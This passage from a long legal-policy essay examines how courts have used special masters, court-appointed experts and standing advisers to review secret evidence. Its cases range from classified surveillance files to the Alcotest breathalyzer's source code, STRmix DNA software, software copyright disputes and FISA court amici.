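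Bass asked for $46,214.19, or about $3.30 per page of the files. The government argued that sovereign immunity, which protects it from being sued without its consent, also protected it from the bill. It also argued that Armstrong had not won, that no payment was due before a final judgment, and that Bass charged too much. Oberdorfer rejected all these objections. Under the appointment order, the losing side was to pay the larger share, but he split the bill equally because Armstrong had won only in part and both sides had benefited from Bass's work.

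Oberdorfer thought that Bass had given the department's reviewers a "fresh, dispassionate perspective" and had helped prompt the new review. This is good evidence that the arrangement worked, though it comes from the judge who designed it. Nobody tested whether another qualified reader would have chosen different documents. Oberdorfer also credited Armstrong's persistence and the government's later cooperation, so the size of Bass's contribution is uncertain.

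### An expert to judge the danger of disclosure

In 2006, a group of customers sued AT&T, claiming that it had given the National Security Agency warrantless access to nearly all its customers' communications. The government joined the case and asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss it under the state secrets privilege. On July 20, he refused and, in the same order, proposed to appoint an expert under Rule 706 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2006).

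The expert would have a clearance for the most sensitive information and long experience in intelligence, and would mainly help Walker decide whether releasing a particular piece of evidence would create a "reasonable danger" to national security, the test from *Reynolds*. Walker had someone in mind but had not contacted them. He admitted that no other court seemed to have used Rule 706 in this way, and told the parties to respond and suggest names by July 31.

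In its *Response of the United States to the Order to Show Cause* (2006), the U.S. Department of Justice objected mainly on constitutional grounds. The president controls access to classified information, as the Supreme Court had recognized in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Judges may see such information because of their office, but the department argued that a court order giving anyone else access would intrude on the president's powers. It also argued that every additional reader adds a risk of accidental disclosure, though it did not suggest that an appointee would be untrustworthy.

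The department also thought no outsider could do the job, because even an experienced former official would not know what current officials knew about operations and threats. AT&T (2006) listed what an adviser would need to understand, including how the surveillance programs worked, where they had gaps, what the country's enemies already believed about them, and how foreign intelligence services would react to a disclosure. It concluded that only serving officials had this knowledge.

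Another problem was that the parties' right to question an expert appointed under Rule 706 would open the classified material to discovery, the process by which parties obtain evidence from each other. The department assumed that Walker really wanted a technical adviser rather than a Rule 706 expert. AT&T opposed any appointment but agreed that an adviser would be the safer choice.

Finally, the department argued that Walker did not need an expert, because he owed the executive "utmost deference" and only had to check that its reasons were plausible. It cited Oberdorfer's 1991 ruling to show how lenient this check was. It added that if Walker had questions, he could ask for another classified statement, as a judge in Washington had recently done in a different state secrets case.

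The customers' lawyers supported the appointment in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Plaintiffs' Brief on Order to Show Cause* (2006). The foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that only the government could offer expert testimony on the danger of disclosure, so an independent expert would partly make up for the lack of an opposing side. The expert could ask whether the government had supported its claims with evidence, whether each claim fitted the passage withheld, and how likely the predicted harm was.

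The foundation also wanted limits on the role. The expert would not have a special master's powers or make even a first decision about what was privileged. Nor could the expert work for the executive branch or be seeking a job there. Walker would consult the expert only after the government had made a basic case for secrecy. The customers would then learn, as far as possible, what the expert had read, what Walker had asked, and how the expert had answered.

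The objection based on Rule 706 is the hardest to overcome. The rule's main safeguard is that the parties can question the expert, but an expert who is questioned freely may reveal secrets. The foundation's plan would have given the customers some information about the expert's advice, but not enough for a full cross-examination. The objection about current knowledge has force when an outsider predicts harm, but is much weaker when the outsider only checks whether the government's claims fit its documents. Bass, for example, did not need the latest intelligence to notice what General Rice had left out.

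The government, under protest, also named a candidate, Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge who had served on the court that reviews the secret surveillance court's decisions. The foundation named three candidates, including Kenneth Bass.

Walker heard the lawyers on August 8 and decided not to appoint an adviser or an expert "at this stage". The *Civil Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2006) gives no reasons. The defendants had appealed his refusal to dismiss the case. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies retroactive protection from such suits, and Walker dismissed the case the following year. No appeals court ruled on whether he could have appointed an adviser or an expert.

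### Whether a judge can insist on clearing a helper

The main precedent against Walker's plan was *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), which the U.S. Department of Justice cited at length. The case was a challenge to the government's right to review former officials' writings before publication. The trial judge wanted help with the classified passages and ordered a security clearance for the writer's lawyer. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order and told the judge to try first to settle the matter alone, with explanations from the government. If that failed, the judge was to weigh the need for help against the intrusion on national security, and the government could then appeal before anyone saw the files.

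*Stillman* concerned a party's own lawyer, who has a stronger reason than a neutral expert to use what the files contain. But the department applied the same reasoning to neutral experts because it was concerned about the number of readers, regardless of their loyalty. Under this approach, a judge must struggle with the material before asking for help, which is awkward if the judge does not know enough to recognize what is missing.

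In *Clift v. United States* (1979), as AT&T acknowledged, a trial judge said she could not understand the significance of secret documents without an independent expert. The appeals court sympathized and suggested looking for an expert with the right clearances. But it upheld her decision to keep the documents secret, which she had made without reading them or consulting an expert.

The department argued that Bass's appointment was different because it had involved far more documents, Bass could not recommend an outcome, and the government had not raised a constitutional objection in 1988. The lack of a constitutional objection weakens the case as a precedent, because the D.C. Circuit approved the appointment under Rule 53 without deciding whether the Constitution would have allowed Oberdorfer to insist on it if the department had refused Bass access.

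### Files seized in a search

Two later disputes concerned files that the government had taken in a search and wanted to use in a criminal investigation. In August 2022 the FBI searched Mar-a-Lago, the Florida home of Donald Trump, then a former president, and seized thousands of documents, about 100 of which had classification markings. Trump asked for a special master, and Judge Aileen Cannon appointed Raymond Dearie, a senior federal judge who had once served on the surveillance court. Dearie was to review the material for privileged documents and personal property. Cannon barred the investigators from using it in their criminal inquiry during the review.

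The government accepted the choice of Dearie but objected to his reviewing the classified documents. In *Trump v. United States* (2022), the federal appeals court in Atlanta removed those documents from the review within a week of his appointment and let the investigators use them again. It saw no reason why Trump would have a personal interest in them or need to see them, and no evidence that he had declassified them. It also accepted that the delay would hamper the government's assessment of the risk to national security. In December the court ended the whole review, ruling that Cannon had lacked the authority to interfere with the investigation in this way, so Dearie's experience with secret material made no difference.

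In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter with more than 1,200 confidential sources, while investigating whether a government contractor, Aurelio Perez-Lugones, had leaked classified information to her. Agents took her phone, two laptops and other devices. Most of the material on them had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones. The government wanted to use a "filter team", officials who would sort the files and pass on only what the warrant covered. Magistrate Judge William Porter ruled that he would review the material himself.

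The government objected, but a more senior judge, Anthony Trenga, upheld the decision on May 4 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). He relied on the First Amendment, a 1980 law that protects journalists' working material from searches, and a 2019 appeals court ruling about files seized from a law firm. The appeals court had held that a judge may not hand a judicial task to the executive branch when it has an interest in the result.

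The government argued that Porter lacked the expertise to recognize classified information. It gave the example of an email in which Natanson passed an editor snippets from an unnamed source. It said Porter might not realize that the words were classified or came from Perez-Lugones, and might return them to Natanson. Trenga replied that Porter had to find documents about a particular subject, which a judge could do with help from both sides. The government could suggest search terms and give Porter the confidential ones ex parte.

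Search terms will not catch every passage in the government's example, especially if the source reworded the original. A neutral reader with a security clearance might recognize more of them. Trenga cited earlier decisions that mentioned special masters as an option, but Porter had not chosen one. For this task, protecting the reporter's other sources from the investigators mattered more than expert knowledge of classification.

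### Why similar readers met different fates

| | Hostage rescue files | AT&T surveillance suit | Mar-a-Lago search | Natanson search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Special master | Proposed Rule 706 expert | Special master | None; a magistrate judge reads the files |
| Task | Choose a sample and summarize arguments | Advise whether disclosure would be dangerous | Identify privileged and personal material | Separate what the warrant covers from the rest |
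| Access to secrets | Had held a top-secret clearance | Would have needed the highest clearance | A federal judge with surveillance court experience | Access as a judge |
| Government's position | Opposed the appointment, but not the person | Opposed any appointment | Accepted the person, but not access to classified files | Wanted its own filter team |
| Who kept the decision | The trial judge | The trial judge | The trial judge, until the appeals court ended the review | The magistrate judge, subject to review |
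| Outcome | Master completed the work | No appointment | Appeals court removed the classified files, then ended the review | Review by the court upheld in May 2026 |

Bass figured in both of the first two cases, which allows a rough comparison. In 1988 an appeals court let him read 14,000 classified pages, and in 2006 the foundation proposed him for a role that Walker then declined to fill. His background in intelligence was much the same both times, but Oberdorfer needed someone to find and arrange the documents that raised disputes, while Walker wanted advice on how dangerous a disclosure would be. The executive claims the authority to judge that danger, and courts generally defer to its judgment.

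The task may not explain the whole difference, because the law and the government's tactics had also changed. The Supreme Court decided *Egan* a few weeks after Bass's appointment, and by 2006 the government was using it to object to any outside reader. The government could make the same objection today to a master with Bass's modest duties. No appeals court in these cases decided whether a judge can make the executive give classified files to a neutral expert whom the executive has refused to clear.

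## Cases about proprietary software and devices

Judges have more control over companies' secrets than over classified files, so cases about proprietary technology sometimes show how well people judged a secret before they could examine it. In the clearest example, a special master twice assessed a machine that tests drivers' breath for alcohol, first without its source code and then with help from experts who had read the code.

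### A breath-testing machine in New Jersey

In New Jersey, a driver whose blood contains 0.08 percent alcohol or more is guilty of drunk driving on that number alone, and a first offender faces harsher penalties at 0.10 percent or more. By 2008, police in 17 of the state's 21 counties got their readings from the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) explains how the breath-testing machine works. The driver blows into it twice, and it measures each breath with both infrared light and a fuel cell that turns alcohol into an electric current. If the four readings are close enough together, it reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so that 0.079 becomes 0.07. If they are too far apart, the driver blows a third time, and the machine selects from six readings.

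Twenty drivers arrested in Middlesex County challenged the machine. The state supreme court took over their cases in December 2005 and appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired appeals judge, as special master. King was to hold hearings on the machine's reliability and decide whether to add independent experts of his own choosing to the parties' witnesses. He added none, and over four months he heard eleven witnesses for the State and two experts for the drivers.

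Draeger, which was not a party, said its software and source code were proprietary. King suggested a standard protective order and invited the company to join the case. Draeger declined, offered to show the software only under extremely limited conditions, and refused to disclose the source code. King concluded that he could count this refusal against the machine, but went ahead without the code.

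That left black-box testing, in which someone feeds the machine samples of known strength and checks whether it measures them correctly. The supreme court later acknowledged the argument for this approach, that how a machine works may not matter if it keeps giving the right answer. In February 2007 King reported that the Alcotest was reliable, including the version of its software then in use, but he recommended a long list of changes.

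One change widened the tolerance, which is how far apart the readings may be before the machine requires another breath. An earlier version of the software allowed a total spread of 0.01 or 10 percent. In 2003 a trial judge described the limit as plus or minus 10 percent, which is twice as wide. The head of the State Police laboratory knew this was a mathematical mistake, but the State had Draeger reprogram the machine to take advantage of it. In his first report, King recommended returning to the narrower range, so he had found this problem without seeing the code.

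### The second round, with the code

After King's report, Draeger changed its mind and asked to join the case. The Supreme Court of New Jersey let it in, heard argument, and sent the case back to King so that the drivers could have the code examined. Its order in *State v. Chun* (2007) called for a single independent software firm, which the drivers would propose and pay for. The firm would have 90 days to report on whether the software reliably analyzed, recorded and reported breath tests. If Draeger objected and the two sides could not agree on another firm, King would choose one.

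The two sides could not agree on a firm, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose one, despite having held four months of hearings on the machine. The court then let each side appoint a firm at its own expense, so two partisan readers replaced the single neutral one that had been planned.

The drivers hired Base One Technologies and Draeger hired SysTest Labs, according to a statement by Evan Levow, one of the defense lawyers, quoted in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*. Levow said both firms thought the code was badly written and followed no defined standard. The defense account reposted in *Minnesota Defendant wins breathalyzer source code* adds that Base One found mostly general algorithms and considered the code "not really unique or proprietary". If Base One was right, Draeger had fought for two years to protect a secret of little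 commercial value. The two firms disagreed about whether the machine was reliable, so King held ten more days of hearings.

Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, revealed the most serious fault, a buffer overflow, in which a program puts more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The Alcotest reserved memory for four readings. A third breath brought the total to six, and the overflow altered the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest valid one, the machine skipped it and reported the next lowest, to the driver's disadvantage. Draeger's programmer, Shaffer, admitted that the mistake was his.

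Some invented readings show what could happen:

| | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First breath | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Second breath | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third breath | 0.084 | 0.083 |

The first breath is out of line with the other two, so the machine should use the second and third. The lowest reading from those two is 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07. Because of the overflow, it misses that reading and instead reports 0.082 as 0.08, which is enough to convict.

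Black-box testing had little chance of catching this fault. Repeated samples of the same test vapor should give nearly identical readings, so the machine would not request a third breath or run the faulty part of the program. The doubled tolerance hid the fault further by making third breaths rarer. The court estimated that, without it, as many as 5 percent of the people tested might have needed one. King could have drawn the worst possible inference from Draeger's refusal without learning that third breaths were the problem.

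The second round also dealt with a safety feature that Draeger had disabled, which should have shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. It also examined a correction for aging fuel cells, which meant that the reported results of the infrared and fuel-cell tests were not always independent. Draeger had consistently described the two tests as "completely independent" and had used this to argue that the machine was reliable.

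Even so, reading the code did not change King's overall conclusion. The drivers' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the supreme court thought these were mostly matters of style or theory. It found that only one of the four main complaints about the software, the overflow, could produce a wrong report. Reading the code therefore mattered a great deal to a small group of drivers, but it confirmed the first round's answer for most of the others.

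### The remedy and its limits

In March 2008 the supreme court allowed prosecutors to use Alcotest results again, subject to conditions. The machine's printout listed all six readings correctly even when the final result was wrong, and Shaffer had supplied a formula for working out the right one. The court corrected the formula, in which Shaffer had used the doubled tolerance, and ordered the State to apply it in every pending case with three breaths and to put the calculations in evidence. Readings had to fall within 0.005 of their average or within 5 percent of it, whichever was greater, to prove guilt on their own.

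The State also had to have the overflow repaired and the shutdown feature restored. Future printouts would identify the software version, only Draeger would be able to alter the program, and the State would have to give the public specific notice of any changes. Draeger had to offer training on the machine to defense lawyers and their experts. Past cases could be corrected only because the machine had printed its raw readings. If it had printed just the final figure, no one could have worked out which drivers the fault had affected, even after learning of it.

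The parties could also challenge King's own findings. He believed that the average breath was nearly 35 degrees Celsius, not the 34 used by most machines, so he recommended a breath temperature sensor and, until the State had one, a reduction of 6.58 percent in every result. The State objected, and the court rejected both recommendations because it found that King's belief rested on a single study from Alabama and that nothing in the record linked warmer breath to falsely high results. The evidence on this point was public, so the State could answer it without access to any secret.

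The parties asked the court to appoint an independent software firm to review future versions of the code, but the court declined to do so at that stage. According to a later critical report from Seton Hall Law, the State's contract with Draeger barred the State from reverse engineering the machine (taking it apart to learn how it works). The company also would not sell a machine for independent testing or let the State provide one, according to the report. The code had therefore received one thorough examination, as a result of a lawsuit, and there was no outside body to repeat it.

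### A skipped temperature check and a replacement machine

The next major challenge concerned calibration rather than code. Technicians calibrate an Alcotest with heated alcohol solutions of known strength, and New Jersey's procedure included checking the solutions' temperature with a thermometer traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. After a State Police sergeant was accused of skipping this check, the state supreme court in *State v. Cassidy* (2018) asked another special master whether omitting it made the test results less reliable.

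According to the court's summary, published by New Jersey Courts, the master concluded in a 198-page report that skipping the check undermined the machine's reliability and that the State had not shown the results were sound without it. The court adopted these findings. A later inquiry into the drivers affected by the sergeant's conduct produced another report, of 370 pages, according to New Jersey Courts. *Cassidy* shows a different weakness in black-box testing, which depends on the testers being right about their samples. An expert who read every line of the Alcotest's code would not have found this problem, because a technician caused it before the program ran.

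Draeger then discontinued the 7110, and New Jersey began replacing it with the Alcotest 9510. At the State's request, the Supreme Court of New Jersey appointed Richard Geiger, a serving appeals judge, to hold hearings on the new machine (*State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*, 2023). Its order of May 1, 2023, also paused prosecutions that depended entirely on the 9510's results.

The case never reached a decision on reliability. Cunningham asked the State to pay for her experts because her case had become the test case for everyone else by chance. Geiger agreed in August 2023, but the supreme court overruled him in October. The public defender's office then decided that she did not qualify for its help. She asked again in 2024, and in July 2025 the court refused to make the State pay for experts but did make it pay for daily transcripts. She lost a final motion in August and later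 asked to withdraw her challenge.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Notice and Order* (December 19, 2025) dismissed the case and let the prosecutions resume. The court explained that it no longer had a party who disputed the machine's reliability, and that none of the eight other defendants the State had originally identified had asked to take her place. Some of the lawyers had suggested that the court continue without a defendant, or provide and fund experts itself. The court thought these proposals were unworkable and would all cause delay.

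The court blamed most of the delay on the dispute over who would pay for experts and transcripts. Access to the source code was not among its stated reasons. The drivers in *Chun* had found the money to hire a software firm, but in *Cunningham* a single driver would have had to finance an inquiry that affected thousands of others. The new machine went back into use without a ruling on whether it worked. A defendant can still challenge it in an individual case, but would face the same expense alone. A court-funded neutral expert could have removed this obstacle, so the court's refusal to provide one is a setback for the use of such experts.

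Irish courts have recently favored access for individual drivers. According to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants' right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026), a judge ruled in March 2025 that defendants may apply for a full inspection of the Evidenser machines in police stations, and in August 2026 the High Court found no error in that ruling. Drivers therefore don't have to rely on a single intermediary, but a driver who wins an inspection still needs someone able to carry it out.

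### A DNA match and two court-appointed experts

In September 2015, police in Michigan searched Daniel Gissantaner's house after an argument with his neighbors and found a pistol in a locked chest belonging to another man who lived there. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so possessing the gun would mean at least 15 years in prison. A swab from the gun contained DNA from several people. The state police laboratory analyzed it with STRmix, a proprietary program for separating such mixtures that came from a New Zealand government institute.

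The laboratory assumed that there were three contributors. STRmix attributed 68 percent of the DNA to one, 25 percent to another and 7 percent to the third, whose profile fitted Gissantaner. It expressed the strength of the fit as a likelihood ratio:

P(these DNA results, if Gissantaner contributed) ÷ P(these DNA results, if he did not)

The likelihood ratio was 49 million to 1. That is different from the odds that he had contributed, which also depend on the other evidence. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 1,000, multiplying by the ratio would raise them to 49,000 to 1. Even if he had contributed, he might never have touched the gun. He could have shaken hands with the man who owned the chest, who then handled the gun.

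If the program's probabilities are right, people who did not contribute DNA should rarely get a high ratio. Their average ratio is then 1, so at most one in 1,000 of them can score 1,000 or higher, because any more would push the average above 1. Published tests of STRmix had given results in line with this limit. The argument in court was whether the program could be trusted with so little DNA, since the third contributor had supplied about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or eight or nine cells. With so few cells, a test can miss genetic markers that are present or pick up stray ones that are not. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the president had found that STRmix appeared reliable for three-person mixtures if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA.

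In *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner* (2019), Judge Janet Neff of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan heard two days of testimony in May 2018 but found the record too unclear to decide. She asked the parties for recommendations and appointed two experts, Michael Coble, a DNA specialist at the University of North Texas, and Dan Krane, a biologist at Wright State University in Ohio. Both wrote reports, and lawyers for both sides questioned them at a hearing in July 2019.

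Both experts agreed that laboratories should move toward this type of software for mixed DNA samples, but they disagreed about the result in this case. Coble relied on the experience of 45 American laboratory systems that had tested and adopted STRmix. He thought the Michigan laboratory had followed the accepted guidelines and that its result was valid. Krane replied that the laboratory had not shown where the program stopped being reliable, and that the sample from the gun seemed to fall below the range the laboratory had tested.

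The government then supplied further tests, some on smaller amounts of DNA. Krane noted that they included neither likelihood ratios nor false-match rates. Some also used samples from old criminal cases, where nobody could be certain whose DNA was present. In his view, the laboratory had shown that it had run the program on small samples, but not how well the program had performed.

Neff excluded the DNA evidence in October 2019. She cited the lack of binding standards for such software and open questions about the laboratory's testing, and she thought her two experts' disagreement underlined the problem. But if disagreement between neutral experts counts against the evidence, appointing two of them makes exclusion more likely than appointing one.

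### Why the appeals court reversed

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit allowed the STRmix evidence. The Michigan laboratory's additional tests had included a prepared mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 3.2 percent of the DNA and 32 picograms, both below the figures in this case. The FBI had tested the program on comparably small amounts, and 31 laboratories had pooled their results in a published article. In another study, STRmix had correctly excluded 99.1 percent of 300,000 known non-contributors, and most of the errors had involved low likelihood ratios. The judges thought any remaining gaps should be addressed through cross-examination before a jury. They also faulted Neff for declining the government's offer of more data.

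The appeals court also objected to Neff treating Krane as independent. Krane was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert, Nathan Adams, and had already worked on the case for the defense, as the government had told Neff. In the court's view, the only independent expert in the case had found the evidence reliable.

This mistake in selection was avoidable. Krane's connections were a good reason to discount his conclusion, but his question about the missing ratios still needed an answer. The appeals court addressed it separately, ruling that the rules of evidence do not require perfect test records. The court also found it puzzling that anyone would trust STRmix's estimate that the third person supplied 7 percent of the DNA but doubt its results for people who supply that share. This argument is weaker, because a program might estimate someone's share of a mixture fairly well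 and still be unreliable at identifying whose DNA it is.

Secrecy mattered less here than in *Chun*. Adams had reviewed the source code for the defense and criticized its developers for departing from standard software engineering practice. On appeal Gissantaner did not complain about his access to the code, and the judges remarked that his side had not yet used that access to undermine STRmix in general. The court-appointed experts concentrated on how the program had performed in tests. Coble testified that he thought of finding errors as a matter of running samples, not looking at code. That method had failed to expose the Alcotest's overflow. But laboratories had tried STRmix on many more kinds of sample, including ones close to the difficult case, and Adams had also read the code.

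### Appointed experts in software copyright cases

Companies that accuse each other of copying software want to see each other's code but don't want to show their own to a competitor. Appointed experts have helped by explaining the programs to the judge and by comparing them before the parties exchange anything.

*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) is the leading example of a court-appointed expert who explains technical evidence. A programmer who left Computer Associates for Altai copied his former employer's code into an Altai product, where it made up about 30 percent of the first version. Altai's managers learned of this when Computer Associates sued, and they had other programmers rewrite the copied parts. The main dispute was whether the new version was still too similar. The trial judge, George Pratt, appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of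 Technology, under Rule 706. Pratt, who decided the case without a jury, awarded damages for the first version but found that the second did not infringe.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld this result and set out a three-step test that other courts have widely adopted:

1. Break the program down into levels, from its general purpose to its individual lines of code.
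2. At each level, filter out what copyright does not protect, such as features that efficiency or the computer's hardware dictates and material in the public domain.
3. Compare what remains with the other program.

The second step depends heavily on expertise. Someone who has never written a program can see that two programs share a structure, but can hardly tell whether there was another sensible way to write them. Computer Associates argued that Pratt had relied too much on Davis, because copyright law traditionally asked whether an ordinary observer would find two works similar. The Second Circuit replied that this tradition suited novels and plays better than software, and that a judge could decide how much expert help to accept. It was satisfied that Davis had explained the technology and that Pratt had made the decision. Davis gave his opinion in a report and in testimony, so Computer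 Associates knew what it had to answer.

In *SAS Institute v. S&H Computer Systems* (1985), a case about the copying of a statistics program, the parties waived their right to see the report of the court's expert. The federal judge in Tennessee ruled for SAS Institute. The waiver made the expert more like a technical adviser, but without the written safeguards that appeals courts later recommended for advisers. A party may accept this to save money or protect its code, but it gives up the chance to correct the expert's mistakes before the judge relies on them.

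### Requests for a neutral to compare the code first

Two later cases concerned a neutral examiner who would review both companies' code before either company saw the other's. One was a copyright dispute in a Michigan federal court over software for the hand-held computers that stores use to count stock. According to K&L Gates' *RGIS, LLC v. A.S.T., Inc*, the defendants asked for a special master under Rule 53 to analyze and compare the programs, and the judge granted the request in January 2008.

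A defendant has a legitimate reason to want a neutral comparison. A company can vaguely accuse a competitor of theft, search the competitor's files, and then claim that whatever it finds was its own secret all along. A federal judge in California warned of this tactic in 2014. A neutral comparison would give the accuser less opportunity to shape its claim around what it finds.

The argument failed the following year in *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co.* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Autodesk, the maker of the design program AutoCAD, accused the Chinese company ZWCAD of copying large portions of its source code. ZWCAD asked for a neutral expert to identify the identical or substantially similar lines, so that the companies would exchange less code.

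Judge Paul Grewal refused ZWCAD's request for a neutral expert. He reasoned that such an expert usually gives an opinion after considering those of the parties' experts, as the damages expert in *Oracle v. Google* had done, whereas ZWCAD's would have decided what the parties' experts could consider. ZWCAD had cited no case in which a court had used Rule 706 that way. Because Autodesk's accusation covered the whole program, Grewal saw no persuasive reason to limit Autodesk to selected parts of the code. A protective order already restricted the code to outside lawyers and experts, and both companies ran the same risk because they would exchange code at the same time. He gave them 21 days to do so.

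Grewal's first reason matters most for other kinds of secret evidence. An expert who compares two programs line by line may miss copying that a programmer has disguised by renaming and rearranging. Autodesk's engineers, who know their own program's quirks and old mistakes, might recognize it at once. If the neutral removed that code from the exchange, Autodesk would never learn that it had anything to dispute. The arrangement in *RGIS* carries this risk unless the master's comparison is only a first step and the parties can ask for more.

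### Who could see the secret and who could answer

| Case | Intermediary | What the intermediary could examine | Who could challenge the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chun*, first round | Special master | Test results and testimony, but no source code | Both sides, neither with the code |
| *Chun*, second round | Special master | Reports and testimony from two firms that had read the code | The drivers, the State and Draeger |
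| *Cassidy* | Special master | Evidence about calibration | Both sides |
| *Gissantaner* | Two court-appointed experts | The hearing record and the laboratory's tests | Both sides; a defense expert had read the code |
| *Altai* | Court-appointed expert | Both companies' programs | Both sides, at trial |
| *SAS* | Court-appointed expert | The disputed software | Neither side saw the report |
| *RGIS* | Special master | Both companies' code | Both sides, but at first without each other's code |
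| *Autodesk* | None; the judge refused | Not applicable | Each side's outside lawyers and experts could read the other's code |

The table omits *Cunningham* because the case ended before the special master could report. In the other cases, the person who advised or reported to the court was often not the one who read the secret material. King relied on two firms hired by opposing sides, and Neff's experts relied mainly on test records. Davis comes closest to being an interpreter who studies the material and explains it in open court, but he worked in a bench trial between two software companies that could each afford to check his work.

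*Chun* is the best evidence of how much access to the code matters, because the same person judged the same machine with and without that access. It is weaker evidence about who should have it. Draeger's own expert identified the overflow, so the single neutral firm that the court first planned to use might have found it too. But the expert knew that the drivers' firm was also reading the code, which gave Draeger a strong reason to disclose a fault before its opponents did.

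## Standing advisers and technical committees with access to secrets

Court-appointed experts and special masters usually leave when their case ends, which is why no independent reviewer remained to examine later versions of the Alcotest's code. A permanent citizen panel would need advisers who could review the same secrets year after year. Three American bodies were set up to do this, one attached to a secret court and two overseeing large technology companies. Long service lets advisers learn a complicated system and check whether earlier promises were kept, but it also gives them time to grow too comfortable with the people they review.

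### Advisers to the surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on secret government requests for surveillance inside the United States. For most of the court's history, its judges heard only from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the presiding judges of the court and its appeals court to name at least five outside advisers, called amici curiae (friends of the court). They must have expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. A judge facing a novel or significant question of law must appoint one, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. A judge may also appoint one in any other matter, including for technical help. Since 2018 the court has been able to pay them.

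The court chooses the advisers, but the executive branch decides who gets a security clearance. An appointed adviser may read the government's application and whatever else the judge considers relevant. The government can still withhold privileged information, but these judges have a power that Judge Walker lacked in the AT&T case. The government usually needs their approval before it can begin surveillance, and a judge who thinks an adviser has seen too little can refuse to give it.

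Adviser appointments are rare. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. The office's annual reports for the first few years show fewer than ten adviser appointments a year, with none in 2017. These figures somewhat understate the advisers' influence. In three matters in 2017, the court told the government that it was considering appointing an adviser, and the government then dropped the application or changed it in a way that removed the new legal question.

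The count is also low because the advisers are meant for new questions of law, which most applications don't raise. As a result, nobody outside the government checks the facts in those applications. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without appointing an adviser. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The court brought in an outsider, David Kris, only after that report, to assess the FBI's plans for avoiding such mistakes. An adviser who had read only the applications might still have missed the omissions, because the contrary evidence was in the FBI's files.

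The first five advisers were all lawyers. The court later added a few technologists, including Ben Johnson, a co-founder of security software companies, but the published opinions mostly show advisers arguing about law. The best-known example concerns Section 702, which let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The court reviewed the program's rules each year instead of issuing individual warrants. The program also picked up messages to and from Americans, and the FBI searched the results for Americans' names.

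In 2018 a new law required the FBI to keep a record of those searches. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The court's advisers argued that this broke the law, and that agents should also write down their reason for a search before reading any messages it turned up. Judge James Boasberg agreed about the log and adopted the advisers' idea of a written reason. The appeals court upheld the ruling on the log in 2019, the FBI changed its rules, and the government published the opinions. The advisers clearly mattered, since no one else would have argued against the FBI's plan. But they found no new facts, and the evidence of improper searches came from the government's own reports to the court.

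In 2024, Congress made appointing advisers the normal practice in the yearly review of Section 702, but it also narrowed what they could say. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of the program, told Congress in January 2026 that the new law limited the issues advisers may address and tilted selection toward former government personnel (Goitein (2026)). Advisers who have worked in intelligence can read a classified file faster and may spot what is missing, but they may also share the agencies' assumptions. This concern about selection is not evidence that any adviser favored a former employer. No leak by an adviser is publicly known, although the public might not hear of one in a secret court.

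Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on renewing it. Surveillance under it continued because the court had approved the program in March for another year, according to *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing by the privacy group EPIC. Unless Congress acts, the older rules in Title I of the surveillance act will govern once that approval expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. The provision on advisers is in Title I and so survives, but the yearly review that gave them their most regular work would end.

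### Microsoft's special master and technical committee

The surveillance court's advisers read what the government submits, but Microsoft's technical committee could go into the company and inspect it directly, and did so for about eight years. The courts' first attempt to appoint an outsider in the Microsoft litigation had gone badly.

In December 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor then at Harvard, as special master in the dispute over Microsoft's web browser. He did so on his own initiative, without first asking the parties. Lessig was to take evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Microsoft accused him of bias and produced an email in which he had joked to an acquaintance at Netscape, its main rival in browsers, that he had sold his soul by installing Microsoft's browser. Jackson kept him on. The D.C. Circuit suspended Lessig's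 work in February 1998 and cancelled the appointment in June, in the ruling that called a Rule 706 expert a better way to get technical help. It cancelled the appointment mainly because the judge himself had to decide the central question in the case, whether Microsoft had broken an earlier settlement, rather than because of the email.

The committee that began work after the final judgments of November 2002 had a more modest job. By then Microsoft had lost on the main question and had agreed to the committee in a settlement with the Justice Department and some of the states that had sued. Microsoft and the plaintiffs each chose one member, those two chose the third, and the court appointed all three. Microsoft paid for the committee's work. The states that had refused to settle opposed the committee at first but later hired their own expert, Craig Hunt, to join in its work.

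The committee spent most of its effort on Microsoft's duty to document its protocols, the rules Windows computers follow when they exchange messages with Microsoft's servers. The documents had to be accurate enough for a competitor to build a server that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own servers did. The parties expected the documents by February 2003.

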